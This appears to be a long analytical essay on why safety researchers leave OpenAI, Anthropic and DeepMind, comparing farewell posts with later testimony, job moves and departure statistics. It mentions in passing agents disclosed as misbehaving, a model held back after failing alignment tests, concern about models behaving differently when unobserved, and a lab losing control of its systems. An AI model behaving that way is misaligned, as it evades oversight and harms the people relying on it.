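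The record so far is consistent with safety researchers having a stronger motive to speak than directors do. If public disagreements were as rare among departing safety researchers as in the filings Eckstein and Granov sampled, about one exit in 950 would involve one. OpenAI's safety teams have probably never lost 950 people in total, yet Jan Leike and David Robinson both publicly blamed the company. The comparison is rough, because companies wrote those filings, while Leike and Robinson spoke for themselves. Still, if more of the people with a dispute say so, fewer of them remain among those who give a harmless reason. An AI researcher's harmless reason therefore probably deserves somewhat more trust than a director's.

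AI safety researchers belong to a small community that argues a lot in public. An outright lie is riskier in a farewell post than in an exit interview, because well-informed colleagues will read the post, while only the employer hears the interview. Leaving something out of the post is not much riskier than leaving it out of the interview.

Hidden disputes at AI labs may be harder to detect afterwards. Fahlenbrach and colleagues could compare exits with later events because accounting trouble often ends in a lawsuit or a correction. If a lab cuts a test from six weeks to two and the released model turns out fine, no later event would reveal that a researcher had objected to the cut and perhaps resigned over it.

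A follow-up survey like the one by Lefkowitz and Katz would suit the labs better. An independent researcher could ask former safety staff in confidence, 18 months after they left, whether they had a dispute and whether they would have stayed without it. The researcher could also ask people who stayed whether they had similar disputes. Anonymity would be hard to guarantee, though. Only one head of safety systems left OpenAI in July 2026, so any published answer from someone in that job would identify him.

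## Comparison with colleagues who left and criticised

Until someone runs such a survey, the best substitute is the account of a colleague who did speak out. People on the same team share bosses, deadlines and budgets, so if one of them leaves and publicly blames the company, we learn something about the conditions a quieter colleague worked under. We learn less about why the quieter colleague left.

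### Leike's complaint and his team

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in mid-May 2024 and gave his reasons on X that Friday. His best-known line, quoted in The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*, was that the company's "safety culture and processes" had come second to products. He also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

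The complaint about computing power matters most here, because the whole team needed it. When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in 2023, it promised the team 20% of its computing power, according to The Next Web. The complaint also brings Leike closer to contradicting John Schulman, who praised the company's investment in alignment research. Both could still be right if the shortage eased after May, or if the leaders were more willing to pay for researchers than for computing power.

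Fortune names seven other AGI safety researchers who, like Schulman, left after Leike: Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. If Leike's team was short of computing power, someone on it who left that summer without giving a reason was probably affected too. It is less certain that they blamed OpenAI's leaders, since most teams at an AI lab want more computing power than they get. It is less certain still that the shortage contributed to their decision to leave.

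Leike's job also gave him a different view. As co-lead, he presumably had to request computing power and deal with refusals, while researchers who ran small experiments might rarely have needed more than they had.

People who know the same facts can judge them differently. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Leike, left in the same week and said he was confident in OpenAI. Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, who wrote a paper with Leike in December 2023, were still publishing alignment research at OpenAI in 2025. They had worked under much the same conditions as Leike, so those conditions did not drive everyone out.

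Some researchers who shared Leike's complaint may have kept quiet even after he showed that it was possible to speak out, because he had left them with less to add. A junior researcher who fully agreed with him might reasonably have felt that Leike had already made the point to a much larger audience, and that repeating it would only annoy people.

Some people may also have left because Leike did, even if they had no dispute with OpenAI themselves. OpenAI closed Superalignment after its two leaders resigned, so a researcher who had joined to work for them lost both bosses and the team almost at once. Rosie Campbell, who worked with Miles Brundage on AGI readiness, described a similar situation when she left later that year. She told colleagues in a farewell message that, now that Brundage had gone and OpenAI had dissolved their team, she thought she could pursue the company's mission more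 effectively from outside.

### Robinson's essay

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also helped draft the Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI decides whether a model is too risky to release.

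He mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, finds problems and then strengthens the safeguards. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* summarises his argument that this method makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures are growing as models become more capable. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. He also wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking, and he wants it before anyone builds much more capable systems.

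OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Only days before the essay appeared, it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in alignment tests. The cancellation shows that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a launch, but it doesn't answer Robinson's complaint that the company relies too much on catching problems late.

Robinson belonged to the Safety Systems team, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Johannes Heidecke had led that team until July, so the essay is better evidence of Heidecke's working conditions than of most other leavers'. OpenAI has confirmed part of what Robinson described. In July its research chief, Mark Chen, told Wired that the company was training models at a "much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, according to Gizmodo. Heidecke must have felt that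 pressure. But Chen concluded that safety work needed better coordination, while Robinson concluded that the culture was broken, and Heidecke could have agreed with either.

Robinson also had evidence that Heidecke may have lacked. He cited the July break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's later disclosures of misbehaving agents. Heidecke left a few weeks before OpenAI confirmed the break-in (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*). If Robinson had left for another job in June, he might have written a sincere, friendly farewell.

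Robinson wrote that he was joining a "parade of former colleagues", at OpenAI and other companies, who had decided that the current path was unacceptable. He names none of them in the passages that Mint quotes, and he may have meant only people who had spoken out, such as Jacob Coxon, rather than everyone who had recently left OpenAI's safety teams.

CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported three exits in the same week, which OpenAI attributed to a breach of its information rules. These exits should not count among that autumn's protests either, because the researchers did not choose to leave, though they might have had complaints much like Robinson's.

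### People who warn about AI but don't blame their employer

Leike and Robinson blamed OpenAI, while Schulman defended its support for his field. Other leavers don't fit either description.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, announced in May 2023 that he had left Google. He complained on Twitter that a New York Times interview with him implied he had left to criticise the company. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google, and that Google had "acted very responsibly". He was 75, and he also said it was time to retire.

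Hinton said that AI is dangerous and that working for Google had made it awkward to say so, but he denied that he left because of Google's conduct. Whether he "left over safety" depends on what the phrase means, since he might have stayed longer if he had not been worried about AI, but he described no disagreement with his bosses about how to handle it. His praise of Google deserves more weight than most farewell compliments because a newspaper had just given him an easy chance to criticise the company and he declined it.

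Miles Brundage was harder on his employer, OpenAI, though he criticised it alongside other labs. The Verge's *Departing OpenAI leader says no company is ready for AGI* (2024) quotes him as writing that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" and that the world isn't either. In the essay announcing his resignation, he wrote that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He had not always agreed with how OpenAI reviewed its employees' publications, but he thought it reasonable for a company to have some limits and had helped write OpenAI's.

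So Brundage said that he had disagreed with OpenAI and that this contributed to his leaving, but he did not accuse it of acting badly. It is debatable whether this was a safety dispute, and his explanation doesn't settle the question. If OpenAI had held up his papers on the risks of AI, then its publication rules affected how much outsiders knew about those risks, and a disagreement about the rules was partly about safety. If it had only been slow to approve papers on other subjects, the disagreement was about academic freedom.

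Mrinank Sharma's letter is vaguer than either. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes his remark that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He wrote that he had seen this in himself, in the organisation and in society more broadly, which includes Anthropic but hardly singles it out. He named no launch, decision or manager, but he also did not write that Anthropic had behaved responsibly, as Hinton did of Google.

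Brundage described a rule that applied to other policy researchers at OpenAI, so a colleague who left for a university "to write more freely" may have had the same problem. Sharma described a pressure without saying what it led anyone to do, so his letter gives outsiders little to look for in other exits. Hinton's case shows that a researcher can be frightened of AI and still have no complaint about the employer. Alarming views about AI alone therefore don't show that a quiet farewell hid a dispute.

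### Four exits in July 2026

In the summer of 2026 several safety leaders left OpenAI within weeks of each other, and none of them publicly blamed the company at the time. People who find this suspicious usually argue that so many exits at once could not all be innocent, even if any one of them could be.

Some of OpenAI's business leaders left in the same weeks:

| Person | Job at OpenAI | Left or announced exit | Reported reason |
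|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist | July | Long-considered move; safety work outside a lab |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | July | None from him; the company described a reorganisation |
| Sandhini Agarwal | Former leader of safety teams | July | None |
| Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics | July | None |
| Fidji Simo | Head of applications | July | Health |
| Brad Lightcap | Former chief operating officer | August | To "start something new" |
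| Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer | August | None from her; the company cited changes in its business |

Agarwal's exit is almost a blank. Axios reported that she left in July and had previously led safety teams, but gave no reason.

More is known about Bakalar, though not about her motives. She joined OpenAI in August 2025 from Meta, where she had been chief ethicist. At OpenAI she worked on ethical approaches to building models and on debates about machine consciousness. OpenAI did not announce her departure, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026), and it became public only when the Financial Times reported it in August. *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure* (Ramesh, 2026) relays the newspaper's report that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that OpenAI did not plan to replace her directly. A spokesperson thanked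 her and said that AI ethics did not belong to any single person or team.

OpenAI's decision not to replace her suggests it did not think it needed a separate ethicist. She may have left because she disagreed, or OpenAI may have reconsidered the job only after she resigned. In March she had told IE Insights that single multi-billion-dollar corporations should not dictate the rules for technologies that affect billions of people. That is an uncomfortable opinion for an OpenAI employee, but it is weak evidence of a quarrel because she expressed it publicly while she worked there.

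### How surprising is a cluster?

To judge whether four exits are unusual, we need to know how many to expect. Suppose a company has 40 senior safety staff and 20% of them leave in a typical year. That is 8 exits a year, or an average of about 1.33 every two months.

If people leave independently of each other, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting random events, gives the probability of each number of exits in a particular two months:

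- none: 26.4%
- one: 35.1%
- two: 23.4%
- three: 10.4%

The probability of four or more exits is about 5%, so four exits look fairly surprising if we chose those two months in advance.

But nobody chose July and August in advance. People noticed the exits and then asked how likely they were. A year contains six such periods, and the probability that at least one of them has four or more exits is:

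1 − 0.9535⁶ ≈ 25%

A company like this would have such a cluster about once every four years even if the exits were unrelated. The true rate is higher, because this estimate leaves out clusters that start in one period and end in the next.

One could argue for one-month periods instead of two-month ones, since all four left or announced their exits in July. The probability of four or more exits would then fall to about 0.5% in a given month and 6% in at least one month of the year, making coincidence look much less likely. But choosing the shortest period that contains all the events makes almost any group of events look more remarkable than it is.

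Who is counted matters just as much. Gizmodo's writer admitted to defining safety leadership "loosely" when listing OpenAI's departures. Bakalar was an ethicist, and Achiam's last job was to think about the future. Leaving out Bakalar lowers the count to three departures in two months, and the chance of at least that many rises from 5% to about 15%.

The result also depends heavily on the turnover rate:

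| Yearly turnover among 40 people | Expected exits in two months | Chance of four or more in a given two months | Chance in at least one of six such periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.5% | 3% |
| 20% | 1.33 | 5% | 25% |
| 30% | 2.00 | 14% | 60% |

Real turnover figures exist only for AI companies as a whole. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in a 2025 report on tech workers that 67% of OpenAI's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 80% at Anthropic. If people leave at a steady rate, about 18% leave OpenAI each year and about 11% leave Anthropic. The invented 20% is therefore plausible for OpenAI, though senior safety staff may leave more or less often than other employees. The same cluster of departures would be more surprising at Anthropic.

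By the same reasoning, ordinary turnover can't explain the 2024 exits from OpenAI if Daniel Kokotajlo's count is even roughly right. At 20% turnover a year, the company's roughly 30 AGI safety staff would have lost about 6 people in a full year, but he counted about 14 departures, mostly within months. Something else drove many of them out together. Leike named one possible cause, and the closure of their team and the loss of its leaders are others.

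### Causes the exits might share

Even when coincidence can't explain a cluster of departures, the common cause may have nothing to do with safety. On 17 April 2026, three OpenAI executives, Kevin Weil, Bill Peebles and Srinivas Narayanan, announced that they were leaving, which would have looked sinister if they had been on a safety team. The Indian Express' *OpenAI sees executive departures amid enterprise pivot, pullback from ‘side quests’* (2026) explains that OpenAI had just shut down Peebles's video app and was moving Weil's science group into other research teams. Narayanan reportedly wanted more time with his family.

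Simo, Lightcap and Dresser, all business executives, also left that summer within about six weeks. They worked for the same company as the safety leaders but not on safety, so their exits weaken the argument that the cluster of safety departures had a cause specific to safety. The exits don't refute it, because nobody has published the number of senior people on each side. Three exits among 100 business leaders, for example, would be a much lower rate than four among 40 safety leaders.

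Lightcap wrote that the world needed to get "a few important new things" right as AI advanced, and that he would help OpenAI's mission from "a different vantage point". Achiam, the former head of mission alignment, had said something very similar a month earlier about serving the mission from outside. The similarity suggests that this may simply be how people leaving OpenAI say goodbye, although it can sound like a coded complaint when it comes from someone who held Achiam's role.

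Other journalists grouped the same exits differently. Hinchliffe (2026), in *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives*, described Dresser's exit as one of many among senior women hired over the previous two years. Bakalar's exit could fit that pattern too. Axios connected the business exits to OpenAI's preparations to sell shares to the public, and one of its unnamed sources called them a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI swaps chief revenue officer amid executive departures*, also pointed to the company's competition with Anthropic.

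Preparing for a stock-market listing could also affect safety staff if it made OpenAI focus more on revenue or reorganise their teams. Axios, citing Wired, described a messy reorganisation of the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team in July and moved senior employees elsewhere. OpenAI denied this to ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026) and said that the research leaders in these areas all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

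Reorganisation is probably the best single explanation for the July cluster, since it directly changed the jobs of at least some of the people who left. But, as in Heidecke's case, we can't tell from it whether safety was involved.

Money may also have affected the timing. OpenAI had recently bought back nearly $7 billion of shares, according to ETV Bharat, and two former employees told Forlini that many people had made around $10 million each. People who have been waiting to sell shares can leave after such a sale, whatever their reason for going. A researcher who lost an argument over testing in 2024 might not resign until 2026, in the same month as a colleague who only wanted a rest. The buyback is probably least relevant to the departure of Bakalar, who had worked at OpenAI for less than a year and may have had few shares to sell.

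## Where the leavers went next

When several people leave a company in the same month, outsiders can learn little from the timing about why any one of them left. Each person's next job is more useful evidence because it is specific to them and can be compared with the reason they gave for leaving. If a researcher says she is resigning to spend time with her family but starts at a rival lab the following Monday, outsiders have reason to doubt her explanation.

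We learn less from a leaver's next job when it matches their stated reason for leaving than when it doesn't. Suppose Dana, the invented researcher who lost an argument over testing, had moved to a lab that gave testers more time. She could have written that she wanted "to keep working on testing", and her new job would have matched her words. A match makes the stated reason more believable, but it doesn't show that the reason was the only one.

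| Person | Move | Reason given | Fit with the new job |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | OpenAI to Anthropic, August 2024 | Alignment research, hands-on work | Good, but he stayed about five months |
| John Schulman | Anthropic to Thinking Machines Lab, early 2025 | A compelling opportunity | Too vague to judge |
| Andrea Vallone | OpenAI to Anthropic, January 2026 | Continuing her research | Good |
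| Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic to OpenAI, February 2026 | Severe risks and little time | Good |
| Lilian Weng | Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI, July 2026 | Health and workload | Doubtful |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic to METR, left in August 2026 | Informing the public about risks | Good |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind to METR, left in August 2026 | High stakes, too little time | Good |

### Schulman's five months at Anthropic

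Schulman said in his farewell that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on work, and at Anthropic he could do both. The Decoder reported that he had been set to take over Jan Leike's old position at OpenAI. If so, he could have led alignment work without leaving, but he chose a smaller job that probably left him more time for research, which fits the reasons he gave.

John Schulman left Anthropic around the end of January 2025. He confirmed it the following week in a post that Neowin's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman leaves Anthropic* reproduces. According to Engadget's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman has left Anthropic after less than a year*, his X profile still said he had "recently joined" the company.

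Two unnamed sources told Goldman that Schulman was joining Mira Murati's start-up, which had not yet announced a name or a clear product and later became Thinking Machines Lab. According to Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026), by June 2026 Schulman was its chief scientist and the company was building "interaction models", which take in sound, text and video continuously and respond in near real time. Murati contrasted them with systems that advance on their own and leave civilisation behind. Keeping people involved in what an AI system does is arguably a form of alignment work, but the company's main business is building models.

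Schulman's departure from Anthropic after five months weakens the idea that he had a lasting wish to focus on alignment. If that had been his overriding aim, he probably wouldn't have left a company with a strong alignment team so soon for a start-up with no announced plans. He had also written in 2024 about the next phase of his career, which suggests he expected to stay longer. Perhaps his interest faded, Anthropic disappointed him, or he got an offer good enough to outweigh a sincere preference.

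Schulman denied that he left OpenAI over a lack of support for alignment research, and said its leaders had backed it. Leaving Anthropic in 2025 could not change what they had spent on it in 2024, but his short stay there might still be indirect evidence of a dispute at OpenAI, since people who leave after a quarrel may take the first decent offer and regret it. However, a researcher who had lacked support at OpenAI would probably have welcomed Anthropic's and stayed. His moves would also fit someone who simply enjoys new ventures. These considerations roughly cancel out, so his denial is about as believable as it was before he left Anthropic.

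There is no sign of a dispute between Schulman and Anthropic either. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Reuters that the company was "sad to see John go but fully support his decision to pursue new opportunities". In his post, Schulman thanked a "Jared" and a "Jan", presumably Kaplan and Leike.

Kaplan's statement is friendly, but he didn't say why Schulman left or deny that they had disagreed. It is still slightly informative, because AI companies don't always part with senior people so warmly. When Barret Zoph left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in January 2026, OpenAI's Fidji Simo told her staff that Murati had fired him two days after he said he was considering leaving, according to Fortune (2026).

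### Two moves in opposite directions

Andrea Vallone left OpenAI at the end of 2025 after three years. She had founded its Model Policy team and spent her last year leading research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental distress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Some users had died by suicide after confiding in chatbots, several families had sued, and the Senate had held hearings.

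In January 2026 she announced on LinkedIn that she was eager to continue her research at Anthropic, "focusing on alignment and fine-tuning", as quoted in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a model's behaviour, in this case Claude's. She did not explain why she would rather do this work at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

Schulman could explain his move as a change of work. Vallone was going to do much the same work, so she more probably moved because of some difference between the two employers. Her reason could be a safety dispute, but it could equally be better pay, a manager she liked, or relief at no longer handling this problem at OpenAI.

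Sam Bowman, a leader of the team Vallone joined, wrote that he was "proud of how seriously Anthropic is taking the problem" of how an AI system should behave. Bowman was praising his own employer, though some readers will take the remark as criticism of OpenAI. Vallone's explanation does not compare the two companies.

A few weeks later Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, moved the other way. On 3 February Sam Altman announced that Scandinaro would be OpenAI's head of preparedness. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro wrote that AI carried "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and that there was a lot of work to do and not much time.

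Vallone moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and Scandinaro from Anthropic to OpenAI, so their moves can't both show that the lab left behind takes safety less seriously. The two might have disagreed about which lab was safer, but Scandinaro may not have thought it was OpenAI. A safety researcher can choose a company because it is careful, or because it isn't careful enough and needs help. Scandinaro's remark about how much work there was to do would fit either motive, so outsiders can't tell from his move which lab he thought safer.

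His exit also came just before that of Mrinank Sharma, another safety researcher at Anthropic. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reproduces the letter in which Sharma gave 9 February as his last day. Both men were worried about grave dangers, but Sharma hoped to study poetry, while his former colleague took charge of similar safety work at a rival company.

### Leaving the labs for METR

Joe Benton led a safety research team at Anthropic, and Josh Engels worked on Google DeepMind's AGI safety team. In September 2026 they announced that they had left to join METR, which doesn't compete with the companies it assesses. In interviews with NBC News, both called for more openness about incidents involving advanced AI, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

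Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. He added, "This is not about one particular company." His main complaint was that outsiders can't see what happens at these companies, so one of them could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wanted companies to report near-misses as well as accidents, disclose how fast their models are improving, and let independent assessors check that they meet minimum safety standards.

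Benton said Anthropic and other companies were underinvesting, and he wrote that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. But he blamed the race more than any decision by Anthropic's leaders, and he described former colleagues as people who wanted to do right and felt trapped. His exit is probably best labeled "mixed", though it is close to openly critical.

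Engels was less critical of his employer. He wrote that he had enjoyed his work at DeepMind and left "because of how high I think the stakes are right now", as quoted in The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). He saw a "terrifying chance" that AI systems would cause immense harm within five years. Asianet Newsable's *DeepMind researcher quits, citing 'terrifying' AI superintelligence risk* quotes his complaint that "the AI companies are all trying to build superintelligence", meaning AI much smarter than any human. He did not accuse DeepMind of behaving worse than other AI companies, so his exit is more clearly a mixed case than Benton's.

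Engels also said that he had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. This detail is useful because outsiders normally see only the job a person took. Dislike of DeepMind alone would not explain his choice, since either offer would have let him leave. Turning down both shows that he preferred METR to at least three leading labs.

Both men's new jobs match their reasons for leaving. Benton wanted outside scrutiny and joined an outside assessor. Engels said he would study where misalignment comes from in training and whether current remedies are good enough.

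METR can look inside a company only with that company's permission, which may have affected how researchers who left to join METR explained their departures. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Someone about to join METR had reason not to single out one company, because doing so could make access harder to get and make METR's assessments look biased. This makes Benton's remark that his exit was not about one company a little less convincing than it would be from someone going to a university, though his comment about luck suggests that he wasn't being especially careful to please Anthropic.

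### Preferences and grievances

Where a safety researcher goes next shows which of the available jobs she preferred, but not whether she had a complaint about the old one. A researcher who likes her work and wants to keep doing it has only a few leading labs to choose from, so if she changes jobs for any reason, she will often end up on a rival's safety team. A researcher who thinks her employer is reckless and wants to do the same work somewhere better will often make the same move.

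The direction of a move is also weak evidence that someone left over safety. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, according to SignalFire figures reported by Fortune (2025), and at DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. If safety researchers moved between OpenAI and Anthropic in the same proportion as engineers, eight of every nine moves would be towards Anthropic even if nobody had a grievance. Schulman and Vallone moved in the more common direction. Some of those engineers may have chosen Anthropic partly for its reputation on safety, but preferring Anthropic for that reason doesn't mean they had a grievance against their former employer.

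The most famous researchers also change labs, and few people would treat their moves as judgments about safety. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind most modern language models, left DeepMind for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, left DeepMind for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

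Pay is an obvious alternative explanation for Scandinaro's move. Tang reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* that OpenAI had advertised his job with base pay of up to $555,000. The move was also a promotion, from member of one safety team to head of another. But base pay is a poor guide to total pay at companies that also pay in shares, and he may have given up valuable shares in Anthropic. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* that Altman had also warned that the job would be stressful.

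Pay is a poor explanation for the moves to METR. A nonprofit has no shares to give, and Engels had offers from two companies whose shares have made many people rich. His choice is good evidence that he meant what he said about the stakes, as Jacob Coxon's lost shares are in Coxon's case. It gives no reason to think Engels had quarrelled with anyone at DeepMind.

Colleagues seem to have mattered to Schulman each time. He joined Leike at Anthropic, and then joined Murati's start-up. He had worked with Murati for years at OpenAI, and she was hiring other people from there too. The chance to shape a young company may also have mattered. Schulman had co-founded OpenAI, Weng became a founding member of Thinking Machines, and Ilya Sutskever started his own company. Founders get money and control that no existing lab can easily match, so a move to a start-up is especially poor evidence of a safety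 dispute.

Research freedom as a reason for leaving is harder to separate from a grievance. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can fool or exploit AI systems, moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in March 2025. He wrote in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that Google Brain had been by far the best place to do research in an open environment when he joined it in 2018, and that the most important change since then was its merger into DeepMind. This complaint about his employer contributed to his move. But if he had written only that he was joining Anthropic to continue his research, as Vallone did, nobody could have inferred the complaint from his destination.

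### How long to watch

Outsiders can check at once whether a leaver took the kind of job they described. It takes longer to find out whether their interest in the work lasted. Nearly everyone eventually changes jobs again, so critics who wait long enough can usually cite a job change as evidence that the stated reason was false.

A year seems a fair period for judging a claim about the direction of a career. If people leave Anthropic steadily at the rate SignalFire's estimate implies, about 4.5% go within five months and 20% within two years. Schulman left after about five months, which was unusual enough to count against a lasting commitment to the work he had gone there to do. Leaving after two years would have been common enough to mean very little. A year also gives a researcher time to start a project and find out whether the new place suits them.

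Other claims need to be checked over different periods. Carlini said from the start that he was joining Anthropic for a year, so leaving after a year would not be a sign that he had changed his mind. Sharma wrote that he hoped to "explore a poetry degree", and applying for one and starting it can take most of a year.

A claim about health or rest is easier to test quickly. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Weng gave her health as the reason for leaving Thinking Machines, but rejoined OpenAI within days to work on recursive self-improvement. That job seems to fit poorly with her stated reason, though a researcher at a large company may have an easier life than the founder of a small one. Her return is also slight evidence against the idea that she first left OpenAI, in 2024, because she thought it reckless. If she had thought that,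 she would have been less likely to go back and work on the technology that Coxon fears most. But she might have gone back because she thought she could make it safer.

Early silence can also be misleading. Benton had intended to explain his decision in detail at some point, but he wrote his essay two weeks after leaving only because Coxon's resignation that week made him want to say more. Someone classifying his exit in its first few days could easily have counted it as a quiet one.

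It is too early to judge most of these moves by the one-year standard. Vallone's first year at Anthropic ends in January 2027 and Scandinaro's at OpenAI a month later, while Benton and Engels reach one year in the autumn. If any of them moves again before then, that would be a reason to doubt how lasting the stated interest was, but it would not show that a dispute drove that person out of the previous job.

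## What leavers said later, under oath and in interviews

A researcher's next job is only indirect evidence of why they left the last one. Asking them again a few years later is more direct, and lawyers in Musk v. Altman have now done that with several people who left OpenAI on friendly terms. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a rival, xAI. He sued in 2024, claiming that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich themselves, and a jury in Oakland heard the case in spring 2026.

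### Sutskever's praise and his 52-page memo

When Ilya Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, he called its progress "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident it would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". He also endorsed the leadership of Altman, Brockman, Mira Murati and Jakub Pachocki, his successor as chief scientist. Hetzner took the post to mean that Sutskever was leaving for a project of his own and not over safety.

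Two years later, on 11 May 2026, Sutskever told the court that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for OpenAI's board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". He called this conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe AGI, according to CNA.

Sutskever had already described the evidence on 1 October 2025 in a deposition, which is sworn testimony taken before a trial. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, posted on LessWrong, shows that he put it in a 52-page memo for the independent directors before they dismissed Altman in November 2023. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the directors' discussions. He believed the board should dismiss Altman and had considered this for at least a year, but had waited until most directors were not obviously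 friendly with Altman. He also sent the board a critical memo about Brockman. He later praised both men in his farewell.

By May 2024, it was public knowledge that Sutskever had voted to remove Altman, then expressed regret within days and backed his return. In court, he said he had changed sides because he feared the company would be destroyed, and he described his reversal as a "Hail Mary", according to Observer. He could have regretted what the dismissal did to OpenAI and still believed everything in the memo, although many people could reasonably have assumed from his reversal that he had dropped his complaints.

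The farewell may have been mere politeness. OpenAI's old exit terms were also still in force, though they never obliged anyone to praise the company. He may instead have regained some trust in Altman over the winter.

Sutskever could also have meant both the praise and the memo. He said in the deposition that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at handling power, and he compared the choice to one between politicians. Someone with that view might think Altman dishonest and still expect OpenAI to do as well as any other company. But "confident" is a strong word for such a resigned opinion, and nobody could have guessed the memo's contents from the farewell. His case shows that a warm farewell can come soon after a serious conflict.

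### The reason he gave for leaving

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Sutskever in the deposition why he had left OpenAI. Sutskever answered that he ultimately had "a big new vision" that felt more suitable for a new company, an answer also quoted in CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. The new company, Safe Superintelligence, was to do what he called "a new and different kind of research".

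He had given much the same reason in May 2024, in a friendly post that mentioned a personal project he would reveal later. Nearly 17 months later, he repeated it under oath to a lawyer who would have welcomed a more damaging one. The later evidence casts doubt on his praise for OpenAI's leaders but supports his explanation for leaving.

The explanation may still be incomplete. "Ultimately" allows for other reasons, and Molo next asked about Sutskever's shares. Sutskever had also lost his board seat after Altman's return, and Hetzner noted that he had barely been visible since. The conflict with Altman probably made a new company more attractive to him and so contributed to his exit, even if the vision was his main reason.

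It is less clear whether that conflict was a safety dispute. Most of the complaints he confirmed were about honesty and setting executives against each other. He connected them to safe AGI by arguing that no large project could succeed under such conduct. That is a reason to worry about safety, but not a disagreement about how to handle a particular risk.

Geoffrey Hinton, who taught Sutskever at the University of Toronto, had given a simpler explanation in June 2024. He told Bloomberg that people like Sutskever wanted "significant resources to be spent on safety", while people interested in profits, like Altman, did not (Fortune, 2024). If Hinton was right, Sutskever and Altman disagreed about how much to spend on safety. But Hinton never worked at OpenAI, and Sutskever did not mention resources when Molo asked him why he had left.

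### Murati and the safety review

Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer, not a safety researcher, but she made a more specific allegation about safety in her testimony than he did in his. When she left in September 2024, she said it was for her "own exploration" and mentioned no conflict. Altman called the parting amicable.

On 6 May 2026 the court played a recording in which OpenAI's former technology chief said Altman had been "creating chaos". She was concerned that he said one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). When lawyers asked whether by autumn 2023 she had found him candid, she replied "Not always" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, 2026).

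She also testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews models before release. When the lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026).

In the same testimony, Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related". An outsider could fairly call it a safety matter, since the board existed to catch dangerous models. But she was objecting to being misled by her boss, and would presumably have objected to a false statement about a budget too. She may have had reasons to play down the safety side, but her own description deserves some weight.

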